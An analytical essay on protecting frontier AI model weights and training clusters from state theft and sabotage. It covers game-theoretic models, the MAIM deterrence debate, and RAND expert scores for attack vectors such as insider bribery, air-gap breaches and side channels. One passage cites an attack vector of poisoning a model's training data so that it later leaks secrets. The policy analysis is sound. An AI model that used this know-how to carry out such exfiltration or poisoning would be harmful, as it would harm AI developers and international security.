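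### A stolen copy stays stolen

Van Dijk and colleagues present FlipIt as a model of attackers who want lasting control rather than to complete a single mission. It therefore suits a saboteur who needs continued access to a training run, or a spy who wants to read each week's research. A successful rebuild ends that access, but it doesn't take back a stolen copy of the weights. Later versions of the game add data leakage. *A Game-Theoretic Framework for the Virtual Machines Migration Timing Problem* (2018) describes one in which the defender can only partly remove the attacker's foothold.

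Rebuilding can still slow a theft. In the example above, the attacker has control an eighth of the time. If it can copy data only during those periods, a terabyte that needs 116 days of access takes about two and a half years to steal. The attacker keeps each piece, so the theft eventually succeeds, but by then the model may be worth little.

How quickly stolen weights lose their value depends on who else has an equally good model. Open-weight models, which anyone can download, limit how long a theft is worthwhile, because a thief has no reason to steal what is available for free. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had lagged the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. It combined many benchmarks into one index and measured, for each day, how long ago the leading closed model had last been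 no better than that day's best open model, allowing for statistical error. When it required the open model's estimated score to be strictly higher, the lag rose to six months.

Epoch AI warns that both figures may be too low, because open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks and the leading companies don't always release their best models. According to the newsletter Interconnects AI, the gap on the same index has been roughly three to seven months since the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model. The lag also differs by skill. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put it at six to seven months for cyber capabilities, which a state thief might want most.

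At a 5 percent monthly risk of theft, the probability that the weights have not been stolen is 81 percent after four months (0.95⁴), 74 percent after six months and 29 percent after 24 months. Because the weights lose value over time, a later theft also does less damage. If their value falls in a straight line to zero over four months, the owner faces a 19 percent chance of theft in that period but loses, on average, just under 10 percent of the initial value.

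Epoch AI measured the four-month lag from a closed model's release, but the weights also need protection before then. A company that tests a model internally for six months before releasing it has to protect the weights for ten months. If the risk of theft is 5 percent a month, it has a 60 percent chance of succeeding.

A company that keeps replacing its best model always gives thieves something new to steal. Over two years it might protect six models in turn for four months each. Each model has an 81 percent chance of not being stolen, but the chance that none of the six is stolen is only 29 percent. A thief who wants to stay level with the company has to keep stealing, so theft is more like FlipIt than it first appears. But a single theft is enough for a thief who needs one particular ability only once.

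### What "state-proof" would mean

People who call for "state-proof" security rarely say what probability they have in mind, but one participant in an online forum debate about automated AI research defined it as an 80 to 90 percent chance that a top-priority Chinese effort to steal the weights would fail over two years. If the monthly risk of theft *h* is constant, (1 − *h*)²⁴ must lie between 0.8 and 0.9, so *h* is about 0.4 to 0.9 percent.

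That is five to eleven times lower than the 5 percent in the examples above. The same defence would protect a model through a four-month lead 96 to 98 percent of the time. A defence with an 80 percent chance of lasting four months would have only a 26 percent chance of lasting two years, so a claim that a system resists state attackers means little unless it specifies a time period.

Another participant doubted that any measures could reach this standard for a file in regular use, and expected companies to reject the isolation this would require. The first participant then explained that "top priority" meant among the few most important cyber operations of the year, or OC5 on RAND's scale. The critic still thought two years was unreasonable, and neither participant offered data.

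The assumption that monthly risk is constant is doubtful. An OC5 operation may spend years gaining access before it takes anything, so the risk could be fairly low in the early months and much higher later. The attacker may also have gained access long before the company trained the model, in which case even a four-month-old model faces the higher risk.

### Strikes and repairs

Owners can repair the damage from physical attacks, so the relevant measure is the share of time a site is running. If a site runs for *U* months between disabling strikes and each repair takes *R* months, that share is *U*/(*U* + *R*). The security head in the Gladstone report expected repairs to take at least 6 months. If each repair takes 6 months and the site then runs for 12 months before the next strike, it is running two-thirds of the time. A training run that needs 12 months of work then takes about 18 months.

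The share of time a site runs depends only on the ratio of its operating time between strikes to its repair time. Halving the repair time to 3 months or doubling the operating time between strikes raises the share to 80 percent. A stock of spare transformers and cooling parts can therefore help as much as a defence that stops half of all strikes. But if an attacker can strike again after one month of operation, and each repair takes 6 months, the site runs only 14 percent of the time. A state that wanted to hold back a rival by sabotage, as in the proposal known as Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, would need to be able to keep striking soon after each repair.

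An owner could instead divide the same computing power equally among four smaller sites. If the attacker can manage only one strike every 18 months in total, the owner loses a quarter of its capacity for 6 months in each 18 and keeps 92 percent on average, compared with 67 percent for the single large site. If the attacker can strike each small site as often as it could have struck the large one, average capacity is still 67 percent, but dividing the sites changes how often the owner has all, some or none of its capacity running. The table assumes that the strikes are independent.

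| Sites that the work needs | Share of time they are available |
|---|---|
| Any one of four | 99% |
| Any two of four | 89% |
| Any three of four | 59% |
| All four | 20% |

Splitting capacity across four sites therefore helps an owner whose work can continue on part of it, but hurts one whose training run needs all four sites at once, because a strike on any of them stops the run. An attack on all four on the same night would also remove much of the benefit.

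Extra copies, like checkpoints, also help a thief. If each of four sites keeps a full copy of the weights and has an independent 5 percent monthly risk of theft, the chance that at least one copy is stolen in a given month is about 19 percent. The owner could split the weights so that no site has a complete copy, but that makes it harder to carry on after a strike.

### Stalemate, exhaustion and breakthrough

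Another game, the war of attrition, models whether either side keeps going. The biologist John Maynard Smith introduced it in the 1970s to explain contests between animals. Two players want the same prize. Each uses up resources in every period it stays in, and the first to quit loses the prize and does not recover those resources.

Suppose the prize is worth $10 billion to each side and staying in costs each of them $1 billion a year. If the opponent has a 10 percent chance of quitting each year, staying another year costs $1 billion and brings a 10 percent chance of winning $10 billion, so staying and quitting are equally good. When both sides quit at that rate, the contest lasts five years on average and the two together spend $10 billion, the full value of the prize. The model also has solutions in which one side gives up at once because it is sure that the other won't. A state with a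 credible commitment to staying in, or a company with clear government support, could win this way without spending much.

The contest becomes a **stalemate** when both sides can keep going and neither can end it, as in FlipIt with equal costs or at a site that the attacker keeps hitting and the owner keeps repairing. A stalemate can still decide a race, because for a company with only one site, a six-month repair lasts longer than the four-month lead over open models.

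**Exhaustion** occurs when one side would lose more than it gains by continuing. The attacker may run out of tools, or the defender may rebuild the system too soon after each break-in for the attack to be worthwhile. The defender can also be exhausted. In *Flip the Cloud* (2015), which includes FlipIt in a larger model of cloud security, an attacker who gains nothing from control never moves. If control is worthless to the defender but still valuable to the attacker, a single attack gives the attacker permanent control. A company that abandoned a site because repairs were too expensive would be in a similar position to that defender.

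A **breakthrough** is a success that the other side can't reverse. Stealing weights that are still ahead always counts as one, but physical damage counts only if the owner can't rebuild in time to matter. If the monthly risk of theft never falls to zero, a theft becomes almost certain given enough time, so the defender has to hope the weights lose their value first. The expected number of successful thefts is roughly the monthly risk multiplied by the number of months the model stays ahead. At 5 percent a month, that is 0.2 for a four-month lead and 1.2 for a two-year lead. A company with a longer lead needs a lower monthly risk to be equally safe, because each of its models stays worth stealing for longer.

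## The argument that rival states will hold each other back by sabotage

In the models so far, a data center's vulnerability is a problem for its owner. Some strategists think it could also be useful, because states that can wreck each other's AI projects may decide not to race for dominance. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) calls this situation Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction (MAD) that restrained the nuclear powers. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang then ran the data company Scale AI. If their argument is right, very good security at a training cluster could make war more likely.

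### Four premises and a ladder of attacks

The argument begins with the premise that states will find a rival's bid for dominance through superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses humans in nearly every domain, intolerable. A state that alone possessed superintelligence might develop weapons that neutralize its rivals' nuclear deterrents, and a state that lost control of it would endanger everyone, so rivals would have reason to stop the project in either case. The most likely route to a sudden lead is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research without human help and design their own successors.

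MAIM also requires that rivals notice such a bid in time and can sabotage it fairly easily. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to critics, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) write that frontier training uses billions of dollars' worth of hardware, in data centers too large and too hot to bury easily. They add that security at most AI companies is lax enough for a well-resourced state to get at their information. Powerful states could also block the supply of the best AI hardware for months or years.

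The last premise is that states can sabotage each other's AI projects without starting an uncontrolled war. *Superintelligence Strategy* lists the possible attacks in order of escalation. Beyond spying, a state can secretly degrade a rival's training runs, then attack openly through computer networks, then physically strike data centers, and finally threaten targets unrelated to AI. Each step gives the rival a chance to back down before the next.

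If all four premises hold, a state considering a bid for dominance expects its rivals to stop the project before it is finished, and so doesn't start. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) describes a similar regime, suggests it may be the default, and notes that it could work through threats alone or through actual sabotage. A data center might never be attacked if threats were enough, but if states carried out sabotage, its owner would be in something like the war of attrition described earlier.

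Hendrycks and his co-authors don't expect the standoff to be stable on its own. They want states to tell each other which projects would provoke an attack, and to leave alone data centers that only run consumer services. They recommend building data centers far from cities, so that a strike would kill few civilians. They also propose inspections, eventually with the help of AI, to make the projects more transparent. Finally, *Superintelligence Strategy* advises states not to harden their AI projects against attack. This advice draws on the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited their defenses against each other's missiles.

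### Seeing a bid in time

The political scientist Jason Ross Arnold doubts that states would watch the right things. They can count chips and data centers, but progress also comes from new algorithms, new architectures and more efficient use of data. *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (Arnold, 2025) gives the example of R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek that needed far less infrastructure than leading American models and surprised senior American policymakers in January 2025. Intelligence agencies would also have to follow many laboratories at once, and each government would have good reason to feed false information to the other's spies.

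A state could therefore miss a real bid or attack a harmless project. Suppose one large project in twenty is a bid for dominance, and a warning sign appears in 90 percent of bids and 10 percent of ordinary projects. When the sign appears, the chance of a real bid is only about 32 percent. A state would still strike if it believed that being dominated would be twenty times as bad for it as launching an attack and facing the consequences, because any probability above 5 percent would then be enough (assuming the strike works). About two in three of its strikes would hit ordinary projects. The numbers are invented, but the example shows how high stakes can lead a rational state to attack on weak evidence. The more often it does so, the less its rivals gain by holding back.

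Hendrycks and Khoja agree that poor visibility makes conflict more likely, but they argue that this is true of any race to superintelligence and that MAIM at least proposes inspections to reduce the danger. They also say that in most projections a recursion takes months or years to produce superintelligence, which would leave time to respond. In *Refining MAIM*, an essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Abecassis argues that the proposal is circular. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, the threat of sabotage is meant to secure inspections, but a state needs something like inspections to know when to carry out the threat. The state could get around this by threatening the rival's other assets until the rival lets inspectors in, but the rival would probably regard that as blackmail.

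The difficulty isn't unique to MAIM, which is a fair defence of the proposal against its alternatives. But mutual restraint depends on rivals noticing in time, and this defence doesn't show that they will.

### Where to draw the line

AI research becomes automated gradually, without an unmistakable event like a missile launch. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, call this a "salami slicing" problem because a state can move towards superintelligence in steps that are each too small to justify an attack. Abecassis adds that a company can get closer to automated research without aiming for it. A model that is better at general programming will probably be better at AI research too, and its abilities can keep growing long after training as engineers tune it and connect it to other tools.

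Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a recursion is a usable red line. They think disruption would clearly be warranted if a huge fleet of AI systems were designing the next generation with full autonomy. They also argue that deterrence doesn't need precise lines, since laws that require people to act "reasonably" still constrain them. American generals have indicated that the United States might respond with nuclear weapons to a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on its critical infrastructure. They haven't said exactly how destructive the attack would have to be, and nobody has yet taken down the American power grid.

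Wildeford and Delaney cite a very similar threat in the 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review as a reason to doubt MAIM. If China disabled an American AI project through a cyberattack, it would risk a nuclear response, and its leaders might prefer to risk American dominance. This is a problem for MAIM's defenders, because if a vague nuclear threat is enough to protect the power grid, a similar threat could protect data centers, and the United States could then race without much fear of sabotage.

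### Stopping a project or slowing it

Wildeford and Delaney, who assume an American lead, consider it quite uncertain that sabotage would work. Owners can rebuild data centers or move a training run elsewhere, and training may become less dependent on any one site. Abecassis argues that developers would probably notice interference, because they track a model's performance closely during training, and return to an earlier checkpoint. Malicious software that destroys hardware would have to spread through equipment of different makes run by different organisations, and the operators could switch off the power before it reached every machine. He notes that even Stuxnet probably affected only 11 percent of the centrifuges it could have reached. A cluster that lost 11 percent of its chips and carried on with the rest would take about 12 percent longer to finish training.

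Physical strikes also have trouble covering enough targets. Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr argued in an earlier RAND commentary, *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage*, that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. Their argument is compatible with the Gladstone estimate for a cheap strike on one facility, since an owner with spare sites can move the work.

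A little arithmetic shows how reliable sabotage would have to be. Let *V* be what a state thinks dominance is worth, *C* the cost of the project and *s* the chance that rivals stop it. A state that cares only about its average return will race if:

(1 − *s*) × *V* > *C*

If rivals have a 90 percent chance of noticing the project in time and a 90 percent chance of then stopping it, their overall chance of stopping it, *s*, is 81 percent. That deters the state only if it values dominance at less than about five times the cost of the project. If it values dominance at fifty times the cost, *s* would have to be at least 98 percent to deter it.

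MAIM's first premise, that dominance is worth an enormous amount, makes this worse. Abecassis concludes that threatening to spoil the project would probably not be enough, and that rivals would also have to threaten punishment beyond the loss of the project. In the example where success is worth fifty times the project's cost and the chance of failure is 81 percent, a punishment imposed only on failure would have to harm the state by more than ten times that cost. Threats of that size belong at the top of the escalation ladder. But he allows that governments are often risk-averse, and that a high probability of losing a huge investment might deter a cautious leadership even when the average return is favorable.

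Rehman and his colleagues argue more bluntly that a state may as well try, since giving up its project would lose it roughly as much as a rival's sabotage would. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that even when the threat can't deter a state, it can push that state towards less risky methods than a recursion and force it to spend on protection what it would otherwise spend on research. A state that hardens its projects while refusing to negotiate would also reveal its intentions. These effects would slow a rival and help others learn about it, but they fall well short of mutual restraint.

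### The nuclear comparison

Under MAD, neither side could gain by striking first, because enough of the victim's weapons would survive for it to retaliate. Mazarr argues in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that MAIM reverses this logic by relying on the threat of a first strike to deter. He and his RAND colleagues fear a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror", in which each side studies the other's research with near paranoia. They also see an incentive to hurry, because a state that reaches superintelligence before its rival attacks may be able to prevent the attack.

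Hendrycks and Khoja accept that MAIM differs from MAD but say that critics judge it by the wrong standard. They argue that MAIM relies on preemption, as in American efforts to disrupt Iran's nuclear programme, so it doesn't need forces that can survive a first strike. They add that a victim doesn't have to know who sabotaged its project, since the prospect of losing the project can deter it either way. This answers several of the differences from MAD that Wildeford and Delaney list, but it doesn't reduce the pressure to strike early. The Iranian example also doesn't address how preemption works differently between two nuclear powers than against a state without nuclear weapons.

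The critics also doubt that governments would be willing to attack. Wildeford and Delaney observe that training a model is now a normal commercial activity, while firing missiles at a data center is not. Hendrycks and Khoja expect norms to change as officials understand the stakes better, and they note that MAD would have sounded absurd in 1930. Iran's strikes on Gulf data centers in March 2026 show that a state will hit such buildings during a conflict, but attacking a nuclear power in peacetime over something it might invent would be a bigger step.

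### Sabotage in models and war games

The formal model in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) supports the first half of the argument better than the second. It treats the race between the United States and China as a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by harming the other, whatever the other does, but both would be better off if neither did. For illustration, suppose each economy grows by 4 percent if neither side sabotages the other and by 2 percent if both do. If only one does, the saboteur grows by 5 percent and the victim by 1 percent. Sabotage then gains each side a percentage point in either case, so both choose it and grow by 2 percent.

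In Root's model, mutual sabotage is the dominant equilibrium, even though cooperation brings the most growth. MAIM, by contrast, predicts that the threat of sabotage will make both sides hold back, so that neither has to carry it out. Root also finds that adding powerful new weapons, repeated play or preemptive strikes to the model makes the rivalry less stable. The result for repeated play is a little surprising, because repetition often helps players in a prisoner's dilemma cooperate. Cooperation becomes possible when the model includes dangers that build up for both sides, such as misuse or the spread of dangerous systems.

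Abecassis reports that in tabletop exercises about AI competition, the American and Chinese teams commonly sabotage each other's projects in secret, which slows both sides down. He had not yet seen a game in which spying, cyberattacks or even physical strikes halted AI development, though he calls the sample limited. Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025) describes Intelligence Rising, a game in which teams play governments and AI companies. In that game, governments that think they are falling behind sometimes use military force to stop the leader from deploying a transformative system.

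Players risk nothing by ordering a strike, and a game's designers decide how much damage sabotage does. The games are therefore better evidence of what people think of trying than of what would work. But like Root's model, they suggest that sabotage is more likely to be ongoing than to remain an unused threat.

### Guarding the weights while leaving the cluster exposed

MAIM depends on sabotage remaining possible, so a state that makes its clusters very secure weakens the arrangement. According to *Against racing to AGI* (2025), if AI projects become highly resistant to cyberattack and other sabotage, the only remaining threat is a ballistic attack, which makes the situation dangerously unstable. Rivals would have lost their less escalatory ways of stopping a project.

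Weak security also helps thieves, who can use many of the same openings as saboteurs. A state might therefore want to protect its weights from theft while leaving its clusters exposed to sabotage. Some security measures would allow this, because they affect the two kinds of attack differently. The table applies the earlier distinctions between theft and sabotage to the measures in this debate.

| Measure | Effect on theft of weights | Effect on a rival's ability to sabotage |
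|---|---|---|
| Outbound limit on data | Much harder | Almost none |
| Vetting staff, isolating the network | Harder | Secret sabotage and cyberattacks become harder, physical strikes do not |
| Burying the site or defending it from missiles | Little change | Physical strikes become harder |
| Spare sites and checkpoints | Easier, if each site keeps a full copy | Each attack causes less delay |
| Siting the cluster far from cities | Little change | Physical strikes kill fewer civilians, so the threat is more believable |
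| Admitting foreign inspectors | Some added risk | Rivals know better what to attack |

In principle, then, a state could limit outgoing data, leave the cooling plant above ground in a remote place and admit inspectors. However, a company can hardly stop a rival state from stealing its weights without vetting staff and isolating its network, and these measures also close the routes for secret sabotage. Rivals could still bomb the building, but they would have lost the options least likely to start a war.

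A rival state may also object to protection against theft. A reply posted under Wildeford and Delaney's essay, apparently by someone who worked on *Superintelligence Strategy*, says that stealing weights is arguably a type of maiming attack, because it narrows the gap between the two states. By that reasoning, a country that can copy its rival's best model has less need to destroy anything. Wildeford and Delaney doubt that one state could keep a decisive lead, partly because China could very likely steal an American model if it wanted to. Hendrycks and Khoja warn that a state with a weak AI programme, such as Russia, might prefer war if it lost hope of either disrupting its rivals' projects or stealing their best models.

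One compromise is to defend only against weaker attackers. *Superintelligence Strategy* proposes keeping dangerous AI away from terrorists, but regards security that could keep out a superpower as implausible. On RAND's scale, that would mean stopping criminal groups and most other attackers while accepting that an OC5 operation will probably succeed. This is a coherent aim for a government, at least while the strongest states remain far more capable than everyone else. If AI tools give smaller groups the abilities of a state, a cluster that one superpower can break into may be open to many other attackers. Companies would also have to tolerate the theft of their most valuable asset for the sake of international stability, and few would do that voluntarily.

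Two RAND proposals reject the premise that vulnerability is stabilising. Mazarr suggests that the United States and China promise not to attack each other's AI projects, and that the United States disperse, conceal and harden its own and build in spare capacity. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, also want to deter conflict by making AI infrastructure more resilient and by developing ways to counter an adversary's AI-enabled forces. They compare this with the developments that steadied the nuclear rivalry. During the Cold War, each side protected its missiles in silos and submarines but left most of its cities undefended. Whether the nuclear precedent favours hardening therefore depends on whether a training cluster is more like a missile or a city. Like a missile, it is what a rival would want to destroy first,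 but it also produces the threat that the rival fears.

Much of the disagreement depends on how suddenly superintelligence might arrive. Mazarr expects many small steps, spread unevenly across fields, so that no single moment gives one side complete dominance. On that view, hardening a cluster reassures its owner without frightening the rival very much. Hendrycks and Khoja think a recursion could turn a lead of a few months into an overwhelming one, and a rival that believes this will see the same concrete and missile defences as preparation for a bid for dominance. Evidence from today's clusters cannot settle which view is right.

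### Delays of months and a standoff of years

Hendrycks and Khoja want MAIM to hold back destabilising projects for some years, until states can agree on something easier to verify. But most of the methods critics discuss would delay a project by only months. A state whose attacks each cause a six-month delay would need six successes in a row to hold a project back for three years. If each attack has a 90 percent chance of success and one failure lets the project finish, the chance that all six succeed is 53 percent. The target would also learn from each attack and move some of its work.

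A delay of months can still matter a lot to a close follower. Wildeford and Delaney put China about six months behind the United States when they wrote, so an attack that stopped only American work for six months would have closed the gap. If both sides sabotage each other, the gap can grow instead. Suppose the leader has 24 months of work left and the follower 30, and continual sabotage cuts both sides' pace by a third. The leader then finishes after 36 months and the follower after 45, so the leader's advantage grows from six months to nine.

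The follower gains only if it can do more damage than it suffers, and the leader may have more clusters and spare parts with which to recover. Abecassis would draw the line much earlier, at the manufacture of advanced chips or at the concentration of computing power in large data centers. Rivals can monitor these more easily, and attacks on them would have a longer effect because they take longer to replace. But this approach would require states to threaten activities that companies now conduct openly, and to give up some of AI's benefits along with the danger.

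## What experts judge attackers can do

The models of conflict depend on numbers that nobody has measured, such as the chance that a state's break-in succeeds. People who attack or defend comparable systems for a living can at least estimate them. *Securing AI Model Weights*, RAND's 2024 study that set out the five grades of attacker, also contains many such estimates.

### How RAND arrived at its scores

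RAND interviewed 32 people. Fourteen held senior posts at leading AI companies, eight of them in security, and four others had worked at such companies. The rest were six government specialists in information security, six prominent figures from the security industry and two experts on insider threats. RAND lists no specialists in physical attack, although seven of its 38 attack vectors involve physical access to a site or a machine.

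The attack vectors fall into nine categories, ranging from exploiting software flaws and stealing passwords to tampering with suppliers and recruiting spies. For most vectors, RAND found a public case of their use against a real system. It included a few others because most of the experts who commented thought them new but likely, or because several experts testified to cases that aren't public.

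The experts then helped to score each vector from 1 to 5 for each grade of attacker. RAND showed them draft scores, asked for corrections and held workshops where they could argue with each other. Most commented on only a minority of the vectors, and RAND encouraged them to concentrate on the scores they thought were wrong. The published scores are therefore a rough summary of the experts' central opinion, not an average of 32 votes. RAND also disregarded claims that existing evidence contradicted, for instance when an expert called an attack infeasible although attackers of that grade had already carried it out. This correction mostly raises scores, because a known attack can show that a score is too low, while evidence that a score is too high is hard to find.

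Each score from 1 to 5 covers a 20-point range in the probability of success, from up to 20 percent for a 1 to more than 80 percent for a 5. The probability is for one operation against an average technology company with only widely available protections (SL1 on RAND's scale of defences). If the vector is a way around a particular defence, such as an air gap (no network connection to the outside), RAND assumes that the target has that defence. An attack counts as a success if it brings the attacker closer to the weights, even if several more steps remain. The score also takes into account whether the attacker would accept the costs and risks.

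### What the scores show

These are 12 of the 38 rows in RAND's table. In a side-channel attack, the attacker infers secrets from a machine's physical behaviour, such as its power use or radio emissions.

| Attack vector | OC1 | OC2 | OC3 | OC4 | OC5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deceiving employees | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Exploiting known flaws the target hasn't repaired | 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Finding and using individual zero-days | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
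| Direct access to zero-days in large numbers | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 |
| Finding a less secure copy of sensitive data | 2 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 5 |
| Compromising outside code that the company uses | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Bribing staff | 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Gaining digital access to an air-gapped network | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Getting an agent hired | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| Armed break-in | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
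| Side-channel attacks | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Military takeover | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

The last four rows show some of the vectors that RAND considers likely to be feasible only for states. RAND counts eight such vectors in its text, but nine rows of its table give a 1 to every attacker below OC4 and a higher score to OC4 or OC5. The other five of those nine are backdoors planted in security products, getting past physical access controls, breaking into protected hardware, using leverage over the organisation, and reconstructing a model from its answers.

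Counting all 38 rows gives a rough picture of how much each grade of attacker can do.

| | OC1 | OC2 | OC3 | OC4 | OC5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vectors scored 4 or 5 (above 60 percent) | 0 | 2 | 13 | 18 | 29 |
| Vectors scored 1 (20 percent or less) | 28 | 23 | 9 | 1 | 0 |

The large rise at OC3 comes partly from how RAND defined the categories. Each OC3 score describes whichever is better at that attack vector, a criminal gang or an insider. A gang doesn't have an employee's pass, and a lone employee usually can't compromise a supplier, so a real OC3 attacker is unlikely to be good at all 13 vectors. The rise from OC4 to OC5 has no such explanation. A top-priority state operation gets the highest score on 20 of the 38 vectors, so it would rarely fail at a step it chose to take against an ordinary technology company.

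The experts gave an OC5 operation a 60 to 80 percent chance of gaining access to an air-gapped network, which is where RAND's SL5 benchmark keeps most copies of the weights. But that score assumes the target's other defences are basic, and an SL5 company would have many more. Getting several terabytes out of an isolated network is also much harder than sending a few commands into it.

### From one step to a whole theft

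RAND didn't score the attacker's ability to combine vectors, so its scores are not the odds of stealing a model. Suppose a theft takes three independent steps, and each way of carrying out a step has a 70 percent chance of success. The theft succeeds 34 percent of the time if the attacker has one way to carry out each step, and 75 percent of the time if the attacker has two independent ways. RAND's table is compatible with either figure.

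The table also doesn't account for repeated attempts. According to RAND, the most capable states can each carry out more than 100 OC4 operations a year, so a state can tolerate many failures if they do it little harm. An attacker who scores 1 also still has some chance of success. RAND assigns each protection to the lowest security level at which the matching attacker scores above 1, so a company that follows the SL3 benchmark may have no specific defence against a method that works for a criminal gang one time in ten.

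An AI company can't easily tell whether the scores are too high or too low for it. If its security is better than SL1, the scores overstate what an attacker could do to it. But RAND also gives several reasons to expect the scores to be too low, including attack methods that outside experts don't yet know about. Many of the national security experts it consulted said that the vast majority of the top-level state attacks they knew of had never become public. This is a good reason not to rely on published cases, but it also means that outsiders can't check some of the evidence behind the OC5 column, because it is secret.

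The scores describe feasibility in 2024, and RAND marked seven vectors as likely to change very rapidly, including deceiving employees, cracking passwords and all five attacks specific to AI. RAND assumed that the attacking state was foreign and working in secret. A company whose own government wanted its weights would be much harder to protect.

The RAND study did not cover sabotage. It excluded attacks on a model's integrity (tampering with it) and availability (stopping it from running), so the table has no row for poisoning training data or destroying a cooling plant.

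### Where the experts agreed and where they split

The experts largely agreed about hobbyists, professional hackers and criminal gangs, and about ordinary digital break-ins through software flaws, stolen passwords and weak access controls. They also came to agree that insiders are a significant source of risk. On attacks specific to AI, most agreed only that nobody knew how feasible they were.

They disagreed much more about what states can do. Their answers also varied widely on spying through people, attacks on suppliers, physical access and wiretaps, and RAND highlights side channels and large stocks of zero-days as especially divisive. These are mostly methods that few attackers use and few academics study. Agreement was therefore strongest where public evidence is plentiful and weakest on state attackers, who matter most to the dispute over state-proof security.

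The disagreement about zero-days matters because RAND argues that software monitoring and a modest number of defensive layers can stop an attacker who has two zero-days, but that one with 50 can get past them. Individual zero-days sell for between $10,000 and $2.5 million, which helps to explain why a gang with $1 million scores 4 for using one but only 2 for having them at scale. RAND cites a Chinese law that requires people to report such flaws to the state before they tell the software's maker. It also cites a 2017 RAND study in which the median time before an outsider found the same flaw was five years. These facts make large stocks plausible, but they don't show how many of the flaws would work against the software that a particular AI company uses.

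Opinions about defence varied even more. Some experts thought the SL3 benchmark was enough to stop every attacker, while others claimed no system could ever significantly hinder an OC5 operation. RAND's table shows the central opinion but not the spread, so readers can't tell whether the score of 3 for side-channel attacks at OC5 reflects a shared view or a compromise between experts who would have said 1 and 5.

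The experts also disagreed about limits on how much data can leave the systems that hold the weights. Some called these limits an incredibly useful form of prevention that need not interfere with legitimate work. Others said they were ineffective and would severely harm that work. This disagreement matters because much of the argument that weights are easier to defend than other secrets depends on such limits. The experts also disagreed about whether a company must cut the number of people with access to the weights to a few dozen or fewer. Nearly all agreed that companies need modern, well-implemented security foundations, and that confidential computing, which protects data inside the chip while it is being processed, would be a major improvement once it was ready.

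### Two later panels

In May 2025, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues put similar questions about algorithmic know-how to 20 experts, ten of whom took part in person. Their study, published by RAND in July 2026, lists 44 attack vectors in the same nine categories. Six are new. Five of these involve people or what people can see and hear: former employees, drawing a researcher out in conversation, looking over someone's shoulder, surveillance from inside the building, and surveillance from outside it. The sixth is poisoning a model's training data so that the model later helps to leak secrets.

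Experts in this study judged several attacks feasible even for amateurs, including compromises of the open-source software on which most AI development relies. RAND's experts had given amateurs only a 1 for compromising outside code. The scores may differ because the open-source supply chain has become easier to attack, or because know-how is stored in more places than weights are, but the two studies also scored feasibility differently. In this study, experts answered yes or no for each attack vector, and the researchers converted the combined answers into a five-point scale. A 5 may therefore mean that nearly all the experts thought the attack was feasible, whereas in RAND's 2024 study it means that the attack works more than 80 percent of the time.

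The later panel helps explain the split over physical methods. Some experts from ordinary cybersecurity doubted that soundproofed rooms and shielding against radio leaks were worth the money, while most of those from the intelligence community considered them essential for defending against a state. The intelligence experts may know of attacks the others have never seen, or they may be used to institutions where cost matters less, and the published findings are consistent with both explanations.

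IAPS drew on 21 experts in cyber and hardware security and concluded that AI data centers "are not on track to be secure against advanced nation-state threats". According to IAPS, opinions about side channels are so uncertain partly because AI chip designs are proprietary, so independent researchers can't easily study what the chips leak. IAPS thinks the chips are probably poorly defended. It also worries that saboteurs or thieves could get in by tampering with cables, cooling or power equipment before it is installed, particularly equipment made in China.

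These panels are not fully independent. Sella Nevo led RAND's study of weights and co-wrote its study of know-how. Asher Brass-Gershovich led the know-how study and wrote the IAPS report with Erich Grunewald. Agreement between the three reports is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between separate teams would be.

### What level the leading companies have reached

AI companies don't publish their position on RAND's scale, so outsiders have to estimate it. In *Security*, a talk dated 30 May 2025, Lisa Thiergart judged that most leading companies were just finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3. She thought a few advanced ones might have started on SL4 and some were still much lower. If she was right, a typical leading company at the time could stop a skilled lone hacker but could not reliably stop a criminal syndicate. To stop most ordinary state operations, it would have needed to reach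 SL4, two levels higher.

Thiergart helps to lead the SL5 Task Force, a group of about 40 people from across the industry working to make SL5 possible. The role gives her unusual access to the companies and also a reason to emphasise how far they have to go. She described the figure as her own estimate and gave no method. SL2 may have been too high a rating in some cases, since RAND's SL2 benchmark rules out the laptop copies she mentioned in the same talk.

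A year earlier, RAND (2024) had listed urgent measures that leading companies had not yet fully put in place. They included keeping all copies of the weights on a limited number of monitored systems (SL2) and running programmes against insider threats (SL3). This fits Thiergart's estimate fairly well if the companies improved slowly in between. In July 2026, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues wrote only that most leading developers might already be taking the measures at the lower levels of their scale for know-how. That statement is too cautious to show whether the companies have reached a higher security level since Thiergart spoke.

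*AI 2027*, a detailed scenario that forecasters published in April 2025, describes China stealing the weights of the leading American company's best model in early 2027. A scenario follows a single course of events, so its date is not an estimate of how likely a theft is in any given year. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues chose not to quantify the impact of stolen know-how, but they cite the project's *Security Forecast*, by Romeo Dean, as an attempt to do so.

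### Whether a company can keep a state out

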